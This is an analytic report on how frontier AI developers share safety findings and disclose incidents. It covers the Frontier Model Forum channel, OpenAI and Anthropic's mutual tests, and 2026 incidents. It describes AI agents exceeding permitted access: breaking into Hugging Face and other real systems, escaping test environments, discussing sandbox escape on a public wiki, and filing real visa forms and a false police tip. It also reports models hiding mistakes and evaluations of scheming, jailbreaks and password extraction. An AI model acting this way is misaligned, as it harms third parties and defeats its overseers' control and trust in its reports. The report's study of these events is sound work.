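| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, tampering with training data, other ways around safeguards | That its safeguards can fail |
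| Threats | Who is trying to break into or manipulate models, and how | That someone may have attacked it |
| Capabilities of concern | Help with biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, a model's ability to act on its own | How advanced its model is |

The agreement between Frontier Model Forum members has no category for a company's own accidents. If a model escaped its test environment, its developer could report the flaw that let it out as a vulnerability, or the escape itself as evidence of a worrying capability. A developer that preferred to keep quiet could argue that neither category applied. The Forum recommends voluntary channels for near misses, but does not list near misses among the things its own channel covers. Two members could therefore disagree about whether the agreement covers an escape.

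The Forum kept the agreement narrow because, it argues, a vague mandate can give companies too many reports they can't use, while important information never reaches the people who need it. A narrow list also makes it clearer to members what they have promised, at least for jailbreaks.

The agreement limits recipients to nine uses, all related to safety or security. For example, a member may use a jailbreak that a rival has shared to test its own model, or to create training data that teaches the model to refuse. The list does not include telling customers about the rival's weakness or reporting the rival to a regulator. These limits reduce what a company loses by sharing, but they are hard to police. Managers who learn that a rival's model has a new and dangerous ability can hardly forget this when they plan their own research.

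*On closed-door AI safety research* points out that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders cannot check whether or how the Forum enforces it. The Forum calls the agreement voluntary and has announced no inspections and no penalties for not sharing. The written rules mainly protect a company once it has shared something. Whether it shares at all seems to depend on the relationship between the members, so this part of the arrangement is a relational contract.

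### Companies outside the channel

Only members of the Frontier Model Forum can use the channel. This excludes SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, along with smaller firms and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. In February 2026 the Forum announced plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. In May it was still working on this.

Keeping these companies out leaves everyone less protected. If a jailbreak works on all the leading models, SpaceXAI may not hear of it until someone uses it, and a disaster at SpaceXAI could damage public trust in the members too. But the members have a reason to keep the group closed, since a channel open to everyone would invite the same free-riding as the banks' centre for sharing information about cyberattacks.

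Smaller firms may also have few findings that a leading developer needs, although a small firm with an unusual product might discover problems the leaders have not seen. Trust is a bigger obstacle with Chinese developers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of training models on Claude's outputs on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). A company that believes this will hesitate to tell those developers how its safeguards work, even if it would warn them about a shared danger.

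### The channel's first year

In its February 2026 progress update, the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which could serve a harmless or a dangerous purpose. For instance, a question about how a virus spreads might come from a student or from someone planning an attack. In May, the Forum added that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies.

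The guidance and test data are the best sign that the channel does some work, because the companies have produced something together. But the Forum is describing its own success, and its account leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge it:

- how many findings members shared, and whether all six contributed
- how long members waited before sharing them
- whether any member described a failure of its own

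A single company could have supplied most of the jailbreaks. A warning delayed by three months may arrive after attackers have found the same weakness. A company can also share hundreds of jailbreaks that work on every developer's models without disclosing an accident of its own.

The Forum has some reason not to publish a simple count of reports, because members could raise the total by sending trivial findings. Its director told Congress that information-sharing channels should favour useful information over volume. But the Forum could publish the typical delay, or the share of reports that concern a member's own failures, without naming any company. In May it promised more updates over the coming months. Its list of publications through July 2026 includes no later update on information sharing.

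Some members have since held talks in a smaller group. In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). Lehane compared this to cooperation between airlines. The article describes no particular finding or incident that the companies had exchanged, so his statement is evidence of little more than that they were talking.

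That same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the US government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety, according to Yildirim's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies also plan to create a standards body together. If they begin to share their best findings among themselves, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft might hear less through the Forum. Stein's model predicts this pattern, in which rough ideas circulate widely and a few firms keep the most valuable ones.

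### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public API, which lets customers run a model from their own software, and compared them with four of its own models. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around their models, so the testers had somewhat more freedom than a customer. But the exercise covered only models that were already on sale.

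| What OpenAI tested | What it found |
|---|---|
| Obeying the developer's instructions when a user pushes against them | The Claude models generally did well, and slightly better than OpenAI's o3 on one test |
| Resisting jailbreaks | The Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| Avoiding made-up facts | The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less and made more errors |
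| Avoiding "scheming", or deceptive behaviour in pursuit of a goal | o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 did best, while o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 with reasoning switched on did worse |

In one test, Opus 4 had to guard a password, and the tester told it to repeat all its instructions. The model recognised the request as an attempt to manipulate it and decided to return an empty reply, but then revealed the password while explaining that decision. Anthropic's engineers could learn from this failure that training a model to recognise an attack is not enough.

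Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), whistleblowing, self-preservation and willingness to help people cause harm, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. The o3 model was the most robust. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). No model from either company appeared to be seriously misaligned, meaning that none seemed to be pursuing goals badly at odds with its developer's intentions.

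OpenAI warned against treating the results as a ranking. In one test, it tried prompts on Claude that its red team had found by attacking OpenAI's own models. Claude's good score shows that it resisted attacks designed for another company's models, but it may have weaknesses that those attacks would not reveal.

Testing of this kind avoids the main weakness of the Forum's channel. OpenAI did not have to trust Anthropic to admit that Claude could leak a password, because it could see the failure for itself. This is like raising *m*, the chance in the repeated game that a rival discovers what a company has kept quiet. But it works only for weaknesses that show up in a released model. OpenAI would not have learned from testing Claude whether an unreleased model had escaped, or whether an engineer had stopped an escape just in time.

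The exercise was also less embarrassing for the companies than admitting their own failures would be. Both published at the same time, so neither company's models were the only ones shown to fail. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 earlier that month and could point to improvements on several of the faults Anthropic had found. The benefit seems to have been modest too. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's results mostly matched problems it was already working on, although some of the scenarios were new to it. The exchange is therefore weak evidence that either company would tell the other about something much more embarrassing.

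### A commercial dispute in the same month

On 1 August 2025, less than four weeks before the reports came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude. According to Crouse's *Claude API Controversy* (2025), Anthropic had found that OpenAI's engineers were using its programming tool, Claude Code, ahead of the launch of GPT-5. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* explains that Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing products. OpenAI had also connected Claude to its internal tools to compare it with its own models at coding, writing and safety. OpenAI called this "industry standard" and Anthropic's decision disappointing.

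Anthropic nevertheless promised to keep access open "for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations", according to The American Bazaar. The companies kept their dispute over commercial use separate from their cooperation on safety. Linking the two would have given each company more to lose by behaving badly, but a dispute about coding tools could then also have ended the safety tests. Keeping them separate may not have been hard, because the companies might have finished most of the testing before the dispute began and had only the reports left to publish.

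The dispute also shows why a developer might hesitate to repeat the exercise. A rival can use the same access to look for safety problems and to measure how good a competitor's product is. Anthropic can write terms that allow the first and forbid the second, but it may have trouble telling from OpenAI's questions which one OpenAI is doing.

Mutual testing does not seem to have become routine. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reports that the two companies nearly agreed to test each other's AI. It describes the idea as one OpenAI might revisit after the cybersecurity incidents of 2026, which suggests that regular tests were not under way. We can infer little from a single completed exchange about whether the companies could sustain a relationship, because in theory their cooperation depends on what each expects to gain from the next round.

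### Contact between employees

Engineers at rival American steel companies helped each other by telephone, and their managers mostly let them. AI researchers could do the same, because they attend the same conferences and many have worked for more than one developer. A researcher who finds a strange jailbreak may know whom to call at a competitor.

Employees of rival developers have acted together in public. Early in 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of AI, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. In July, Axios reports, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies backed a petition asking the US government to help develop ways to pace frontier AI development. Anthropic also joined the petition.

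These letters suggest that many employees feel some loyalty to the field as well as to their employer. But signing one requires no contact with the other signatories and reveals no company secrets. Schrader asked steel managers about specific requests for know-how to learn how often they passed it on. A similar survey of AI safety researchers would be much better evidence of whether they share information with competitors than the letters are.

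AI developers probably have safety findings they could share with each other. *On closed-door AI safety research* reports that, according to current and former employees, some safety research at frontier developers stays unpublished, partly because of how it might look. The post calls this evidence limited and anecdotal.

Company lawyers have good reasons to discourage employees from discussing such research with competitors. The first is antitrust law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside frontier developers that working with competitors could attract regulators' attention. Without a lawyer present, a conversation about a jailbreak can easily move on to when each company plans to release its next model.

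Lawyers must also consider that a candid message to a friend at another company could become evidence in a lawsuit after an accident. The Forum's agreement may not protect such a message.

The Forum's channel could make informal contact rarer, because lawyers can now offer it to employees as a simple alternative. An employee who once might have sent a quick message may now have to wait for approval to use the channel. But the channel has also introduced researchers to their counterparts at other companies, and some of them may keep talking informally. Nobody outside the companies can tell which effect is larger.

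Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic researcher, thinks that AI developers have too little contact of any kind. In a letter to former colleagues, Zarkesh argued that Anthropic had alienated the rivals it hoped to influence and that safety requires communication and trust between developers. After leaving Anthropic and speaking to people elsewhere in the industry, Zarkesh came to think better of OpenAI and its chief executive, according to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs*. This is one person's experience, but it fits the argument by Askell and colleagues that distrust can reinforce itself. People who expect little from a rival have less reason to talk to it, so they have fewer chances to find out that they were wrong.

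### Threats, shared weaknesses and confessions

The evidence that rivals share information is strongest for the kinds that embarrass them least.

| What a developer could share | Evidence that rivals have received it |
|---|---|
| Threats from outsiders | The Forum helped tell other members about OpenAI's threat reports |
| Weaknesses common to many models | The Forum helped tell other members about Anthropic's jailbreaks, and reports that members have since exchanged collections of them |
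| Weaknesses in a particular company's released model | OpenAI and Anthropic found them by testing each other, then published them |
| Dangerous capabilities | The agreement covers them, but the Forum has given no example of an exchange |
| A company's own incidents and near misses | No public example of one member telling another in confidence |

Warning rivals about an outside attacker or a jailbreak that works on many models puts a company at little disadvantage.

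There is almost no public information about whether Forum members tell each other about their own incidents. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. It is not clear from these public announcements whether either company had already warned the other through the Forum or in a private call. Lawfare lists sharing incidents and near misses among the ways that developers could work together, along with testing each other's models, but only the testing has a well-documented example.

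The theory predicts this pattern for companies that value their relationship enough to share routine findings but not serious ones. However, outsiders would see much the same pattern if members told each other everything, because a company that confided an embarrassing near miss to five rivals would not want the Forum to announce it, and the rivals would have promised to keep it secret.

The Forum's progress update therefore cannot settle whether members share their serious incidents. Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that members share these incidents and that they share only jailbreaks. Suppose also that the Forum would certainly publish an encouraging update in the first case, and would do so nine times out of ten in the second. The update should then raise the outsider's confidence that members share serious incidents from 50 per cent to about 53 per cent. The lack of any public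 confession should barely lower that confidence, since a confidential channel would hide confessions even if it worked perfectly.

Researchers could look for evidence that companies share jailbreaks by testing their models. When a Forum member publishes a jailbreak it found months earlier, researchers could check whether other members' models already resist it better than SpaceXAI's do. Members might do better simply because they spend more on safety, so researchers would also need to try jailbreaks that nobody had shared through the Forum. If the members' advantage is consistently larger for jailbreaks that other members found, the members are probably warning each other. Escapes and near misses would be much harder to trace this way, because a company that hears about one may respond by changing its test environment, which outsiders never see.

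## How the AI incidents of 2026 became known

Outsiders can study only the accidents that become public, not anything AI developers may tell each other in private. Many more became public in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both admitted that AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. The two companies have published dates for most of the incidents, which show who found each one, who heard about it first, and how soon a rival could have learned from it.

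### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers publish AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems while looking for answers to their test. METR (2026) later investigated with Redwood Research, another safety organisation, and found that about 700 agents had taken part.

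Hugging Face noticed the attack itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an internal alarm led OpenAI staff to the agents' activity. On 20 July they connected it to the attack and told Hugging Face, and on 21 July OpenAI told the public. These dates come from OpenAI's August technical report.

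OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, neither of which they should have been able to do. In late June staff traced suspicious activity to a hacking test but advised that the test could continue. On 6 July, after agents had caused an internal service to fail, OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the software behind that service, about a flaw the agents had used. JFrog could then fix the flaw for all its customers, but other developers would not learn from the fix alone that their own agents might be doing the same thing.

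According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the people who handled the July failure did not know what the other team had seen in May. The repeated-game model assumes that a company that says nothing has chosen to hide something. But OpenAI's leaders may have said nothing in May because the news had not reached them. A rival that reads about the May events in August cannot easily tell deliberate concealment from poor internal communication.

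OpenAI released this history in stages. On 5 August its researchers said the agents had breached the company's own systems weeks before they reached Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The full report of 26 August included the missed warnings, which were the main subject of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

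### Anthropic searches its own records

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began looking for similar incidents in its own hacking tests. It searched 141,006 test runs and by the following day had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. On 27 July it notified those organisations and Irregular, the company that had built the tests, and on 30 July it told the public. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives OpenAI's incident as the reason for the search. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the break-ins.

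The earliest of these incidents took place in April. Another took place in June, according to a letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar. If OpenAI had warned other developers about what its staff saw in late May, Anthropic might have searched its records in time to prevent the June incident.

Anthropic used some details of OpenAI's case as well as the general warning. It checked two standard hacking tests especially carefully because it understood that OpenAI's agents had been taking one of them. It later built new tests for its own models, including one based on parts of the attack on Hugging Face. In return, it published the full record of one of its own incidents for others to study.

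In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. Staff had found it in August while gathering records for METR to examine. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had mainly blamed the test setup, because Claude had been told it had no internet access and seemed to believe the real systems were part of the exercise. By September it thought its models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. It said it should not have made such strong claims in July, when it was trying to publish quickly. A developer that relied on the July account might have checked its network settings and overlooked a fault in its models' training.

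### OpenAI sets itself deadlines

By August, outsiders were also revealing incidents. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, announced that agents in one of its tests had tried to deceive a real person. KRDO reports that the institute was testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI. An earlier letter from Rep. Casar's office says the worst case involved Anthropic's Mythos 5.

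On 4 September, four independent researchers reported that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had left 18,000 messages on a public German wiki over six weeks (Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026)). OpenAI confirmed its role. Reuters reported that the company's leaders had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI then said it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents.

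Twelve days after the researchers' report, OpenAI published its new procedure and described six more incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*). In these incidents, its models hid mistakes, looked for credentials they had no permission to use, put files on the public internet, and passed messages between training runs that should have been separate. The earliest was from October 2025. OpenAI warned that the six were examples and did not measure how often its models misbehave (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*).

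Under OpenAI's procedure, any employee can flag a suspected incident for review. The company promises to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which usually involve other organisations, take longer. An employee who thinks OpenAI should disclose an incident can appeal to senior leaders if reviewers disagree.

A promise to publish within six days is much clearer than a promise to share "relevant" incidents, so it should cause fewer misunderstandings. But outsiders cannot see when an employee flags a case or which deadline reviewers choose. The slower track would also probably cover incidents like the breach of Hugging Face, the kind other developers would most urgently want to know about. The deadlines are for publication, so they give rivals no earlier warning than anyone else.

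### The escape of 20 September

An early test of the new procedure came on 20 September, when an OpenAI agent that should have been offline reached a public chatbot during training. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that this was the first such escape OpenAI had reported since it tightened its security in August. OpenAI published a report on 25 September, the fifth business day after the escape.

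OpenAI stopped the training run and then paused training and testing of its most capable models. It explained in its report that its safety case, the written argument that the work was safe, relied on the false assumption that the model could not reach the live internet (IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026)). Other developers could check their own safety cases for the same assumption. No outsider could have discovered the failure of an automatic shut-off, which OpenAI also admitted in the report, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*.

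The report may not have covered everything that happened that weekend. Kahn writes that Transluce, an independent research organisation, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not responded to questions about this when Kahn's article appeared.

### Visa applications and a false police tip

In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had applied for US visas. The model was meant to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, it found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The model filed 20 incomplete applications, one in May and 19 in August, and the department processed none. Anthropic notified the department on 8 October and the next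 day published a report that did not name the systems involved, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

The report also described a Claude model that had sent police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Philadelphia police confirmed that they had received it (ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026)). The model sent the tip on 18 July, but Anthropic did not detect it until late September and told the police in early October. The police, who had treated the tip as spam, called the delay "unacceptable".

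Other developers could learn from this case. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts or buy anything, but had not told it to avoid submitting forms. It also switched off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

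### Where the time went

| Incident | When it happened | When the company noticed | When it told those affected | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 11–13 July | 19 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | By September | September |
| False police tip | 18 July | Late September | Early October | 9 October |

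In these cases, the companies usually took longer to notice an incident than to disclose it once they had. Anthropic took about three months to notice the oldest of its first three incidents, then a week to publish all three. A company cannot share an incident it has not noticed, however much it trusts its rivals. But a rival's warning can help it notice sooner, because the company then knows what to look for. Anthropic found all three incidents within three days of OpenAI's announcement.

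The German wiki seems to be an exception, since OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about it for weeks before outsiders exposed it. The table also leaves out incidents where the companies have not said when they first noticed a problem, including most of the six OpenAI disclosed in September.

### Did one disclosure prompt another?

OpenAI's announcement in July led Anthropic to search its records. This is good evidence that rivals learn from each other's disclosures, but weaker evidence of reciprocity, in which a company shares because its rival has shared or because it hopes the rival will share later. Anthropic had good reason to look for dangerous behaviour in its own models whether or not it wanted to encourage OpenAI to share more.

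Anthropic's decision to publish what it found fits reciprocity better. But admitting an incident is also easier for the second company, because the first has already taken much of the criticism. In an earlier example, a company hid an incident because it would lose 20 by admitting it, and its relationship with its rival was worth only 14. If the rival's admission reduced that loss to 12, the company would disclose the incident without valuing the relationship any more than before.

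Public reports also make it harder to punish a company that stops sharing by cutting off its access to other companies' reports, the threat that sustains sharing in the repeated game. If Anthropic stopped disclosing incidents, OpenAI could keep its own reports from Anthropic only by no longer publishing them, which would also deprive customers, governments and researchers. A private exchange makes it easier to exclude a company that withholds.

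Reciprocity between developers should therefore be easiest to see when one warns a rival before telling the public. In the July cases, the companies say they contacted victims and suppliers before publishing. They may also have warned rivals privately, but Anthropic says it began its search after OpenAI's public announcement. OpenAI had little time to warn anyone about the attack on Hugging Face, because it identified its own role only a day before publishing, but it had much more time to warn rivals about the agents' earlier behaviour.

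Both companies promised in September to publish incidents more regularly. They may have been reciprocating or responding to the same public pressure that month, and the similar timing is weak evidence for either explanation.

### What would have come out anyway

OpenAI had little chance of keeping its part in the attack on Hugging Face secret. When the two companies compared notes on 20 July, Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. OpenAI could only choose whether to announce its role or let Hugging Face do so. OpenAI also confirmed its part in the wiki incident only after researchers had published.

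Anthropic had more choice in July, because the victims it reached did not know that Claude had attacked them. But once Anthropic told them, any of them could have told a journalist. A company that notifies its victims gives up most of its control over whether the public finds out, so it may prefer to publish its own version first. The visa applications fit this pattern, since Anthropic published a day after telling the State Department.

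Incidents without an outside victim are better evidence of voluntary disclosure. On 20 July, the day before it admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reported that it had paused an unreleased model after the model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)). Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing the model and describing the problem in detail. Some of the six incidents disclosed in September, such as models leaving themselves instructions to hide mistakes, also seem unlikely to have become known without voluntary disclosure.

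So the companies disclosed more than others were about to reveal. But outsiders had often already made it harder to stay silent. OpenAI announced its deadlines soon after the researchers exposed the wiki, and by then people were searching the internet for more traces of its agents. A higher chance of discovery, *m*, would encourage disclosure even between companies with no trust in each other.

### How rivals and others reacted

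Anthropic commended OpenAI for publishing its report on the Hugging Face attack, then listed ways its own incidents differed. For example, Anthropic had found them through its own search, and its models had used an open internet connection, whereas OpenAI's had exploited an unknown flaw. Anthropic also described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, a claim it weakened in September. These comparisons were useful to engineers, but they also made Anthropic look better than OpenAI. Fortune (2026) described the two companies as bitter rivals when it reported Anthropic's disclosure.

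Companies lose more by being candid if rivals use each admission to make themselves look better. Anthropic did this only mildly, in a report that also described its own failures. Outsiders made sharper comparisons. In its second letter, Casar's office noted that OpenAI had published a full technical report, locked away the model involved and delayed its largest planned training run. The office asked Anthropic what it was doing about its own model and whether it would hold back comparable training runs. One company's candour can therefore lead a third party to put pressure on another, even if neither company cares about returning a favour.

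One developer's public admission can also create obligations for its rivals. Anthropic's October report led a White House task force to say that AI developers must disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). Developers who expect this to happen again have a reason to discourage each other from publishing, and perhaps to prefer private warnings.

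OpenAI gained some goodwill from its openness in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised its help with the investigation, and METR thanked it for sharing more data than the minimum needed. But Hugging Face was the victim and METR was the investigator, so their praise does not show that a rival would reward OpenAI by sharing more.

### Other reasons to disclose

Public alarm probably explains more of the later disclosures than of the first ones. The attack on Hugging Face made customers, journalists and governments ask what else had happened, and each new discovery made a company's earlier silence look worse. A company in that position may publish several incidents at once to show that it is no longer hiding them.

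Government pressure could have had a similar effect from August onward. The first letter from Casar's office was dated 10 August, so it cannot have prompted either company's July reports. The White House demand also came too late to prompt Anthropic's October report, but Anthropic may have expected officials to object if they learned about the visa applications from someone else. Both companies also had to consider their legal duties, even where the law did not clearly require a report.

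Staying silent about an incident is riskier when employees know about it, because they may reveal it to outsiders. In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about the dangers of AI. The resignation came too late to explain the July disclosures, but it may have made managers at both companies more worried about what other employees would say. OpenAI's new right of appeal gives dissatisfied employees another option before they resign or speak to the press.

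A company preparing to list its shares has reason to delay bad news, but it can also have reason to disclose it, because investors may sue if they later find that the company hid something important. Anthropic published the visa and police incidents less than six weeks before its shares began trading. This suggests that companies do not always wait until after a listing, though Anthropic may have judged the incidents too small to affect the share price or too likely to leak. OpenAI was also preparing for a listing, so both companies had similar reasons to be careful in September.

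The order of events therefore suggests that reciprocity played a modest role. OpenAI's July report helped Anthropic find its own incidents and probably made them easier to admit. The risk of exposure and outside pressure can explain most of what the companies did after that, without assuming that they had agreed to match each other's openness.

### The incidents that stayed hidden

The known cases cannot show how often companies disclose their incidents, because they leave out the incidents that are not public. Sources quoted by Mills (2026) in *Scoop* say OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models did something that outside evaluators would consider a problem. Many were not yet public. According to Kahn, OpenAI had acknowledged dozens since July, so the public has probably heard about fewer than one in a hundred.

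That fraction overstates how much the companies are hiding. The larger total includes failed attempts and tests in which staff were trying to make a model misbehave, and most of the incidents are not known to have caused harm. Publishing every one would make the useful reports hard to find. But some of the unpublished cases may be near misses that a rival would want to know about, and nobody outside the companies can judge how many.

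The companies themselves may not know about all of their incidents, so a company that is honest about the ones it has found can still give its rivals a misleading picture. Anthropic's first search missed one of the four break-ins it eventually found. In another case, it learned only from an outside tip in April that a few contractors had gained access to models they were not supposed to use, and the public learned of this from a later risk report (The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*).

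GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the public learned about recent incidents from independent researchers, victims, government testers and the AI companies. These sources are more likely to reveal incidents that leave traces on other people's systems, so they probably leave out most near misses.

Nearly all the cases here also come from two companies. Their models may misbehave more than others, the two companies may search more carefully, or other developers may disclose less. A count of published incidents doesn't show which explanation is right, so it would be unfair to treat the company with the most reports as the least safe.

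OpenAI could make its record easier to judge by publishing how many incidents its employees flag each month, how many its reviewers decide to disclose, and how many of those miss the deadline. Similar figures from Anthropic would help show whether the two companies become more open together or one keeps publishing after the other stops.

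## Antitrust law as an obstacle to sharing

OpenAI and Anthropic each acted alone when they published their incidents in 2026, so antitrust law gave them little reason to keep quiet. A private warning to a rival, however, is a dealing between competitors, so a company's lawyers have to ask whether it is legal. It usually is, but unsure lawyers can stop a warning that the law allows.

### Sharing a fact and agreeing to a delay

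The main American antitrust statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, which means companies cannot defend them by pointing to good results. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

Courts normally judge information exchanges between competitors under the rule of reason. In a 1978 case about plasterboard makers, the Supreme Court held that even an exchange of price information is not automatically illegal, because it can make a market work better. If one AI developer warns another about a jailbreak, the second can fix its model without harming either company's customers. The exchange becomes riskier if it also covers prices, costs or launch dates, which rivals could use to avoid competing.

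Suppose two competing developers agree to hold back their next models for six months. Their customers would wait longer for a better product, so the agreement resembles a limit on output and could be illegal per se, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. Even under the rule of reason, the developers would struggle to defend the delay on safety grounds. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. The court reasoned that Congress had already chosen competition, and that competitors could not excuse a restraint by arguing that competition itself was unsafe.

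| What A and B do | What customers could lose | Likely legal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Warn each other about a jailbreak | Almost nothing | Rule of reason, with little risk |
| Describe suspicious accounts to each other | Little, unless honest customers come under suspicion | Rule of reason, with some risk if they reveal commercial details |
| Agree to refuse the same customer | That customer loses two suppliers | Possibly an illegal boycott |
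| Agree to delay their next models | Everyone waits | Possibly illegal per se |

Antitrust enforcers have some reason to be wary of private meetings between rivals, even about safety. Repeated dealings sustain cartels as well as useful promises, as Green and Porter's model shows. Developers that meet every month and punish each other for withholding incidents could use the same meetings and threats to keep prices high.

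Information about safety can also be information about a competitor's product. If developer A tells a competitor, B, that a model has escaped and that A has stopped training, B learns that it can slow down without falling behind. If B does slow down, a court may have to decide whether the two companies had agreed to it.

### Why a lawyer might say no

A researcher who finds a weakness that probably affects several companies' models may want to call a counterpart at a rival the same day. Just Security argues that antitrust law is too unclear for company lawyers to give researchers general permission to make such calls. The legal risk depends on the details of each exchange, so a lawyer has to review each one, and a busy researcher may not bother to ask. This is even harder for start-ups, which have fewer lawyers.

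Companies also have less official guidance than they used to. In 2000 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce federal antitrust law, published guidelines on collaboration between competitors, but they withdrew the guidelines in late 2024. The guidelines did not mention AI, but they gave lawyers some idea of how the agencies would view a joint project. The agencies have since asked for public comments on a replacement, and several organisations, including RAND, urged them to cover AI security.

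A company can ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion, but an answer often takes months. By then, attackers may have found the jailbreak the company wants to share. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, companies that notify the government of a joint venture face lower damages if someone sues, but this process suits a formal contract much better than a phone call between two researchers.

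These delays should matter less once companies have a standing arrangement. The Frontier Model Forum's members have already agreed with their lawyers on what they can share, so they should not have to repeat that work for every jailbreak. The obstacle is greater for companies outside the Forum and for findings that do not fit the categories its lawyers approved.

Most of the evidence that antitrust law deters sharing comes from what companies and their employees say. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have suggested for years that it is a barrier, and an article in Just Security reports that employees often blame their lawyers' antitrust concerns in off-the-record discussions. But employees may not know whether antitrust was the lawyers' main concern or just the easiest one to explain. The article was also written by people with an interest in the matter, who had developed a proposal for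 an exemption through the Law Reform Institute, which later advised on a bill in Congress. It acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation.

### Distillation as a test case

Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, offers better evidence. Anthropic caught Chinese laboratories using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, according to *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill summary from Senator Schiff's office. OpenAI and Google have published similar reports. The copied model gains many of the original's abilities but not its safeguards.

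Rivals have good reason to work together against distillers, because one that Anthropic blocks can turn to OpenAI, and each company sees only part of the campaign. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggests that companies share account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts (scrambled versions that companies can compare without revealing the text).

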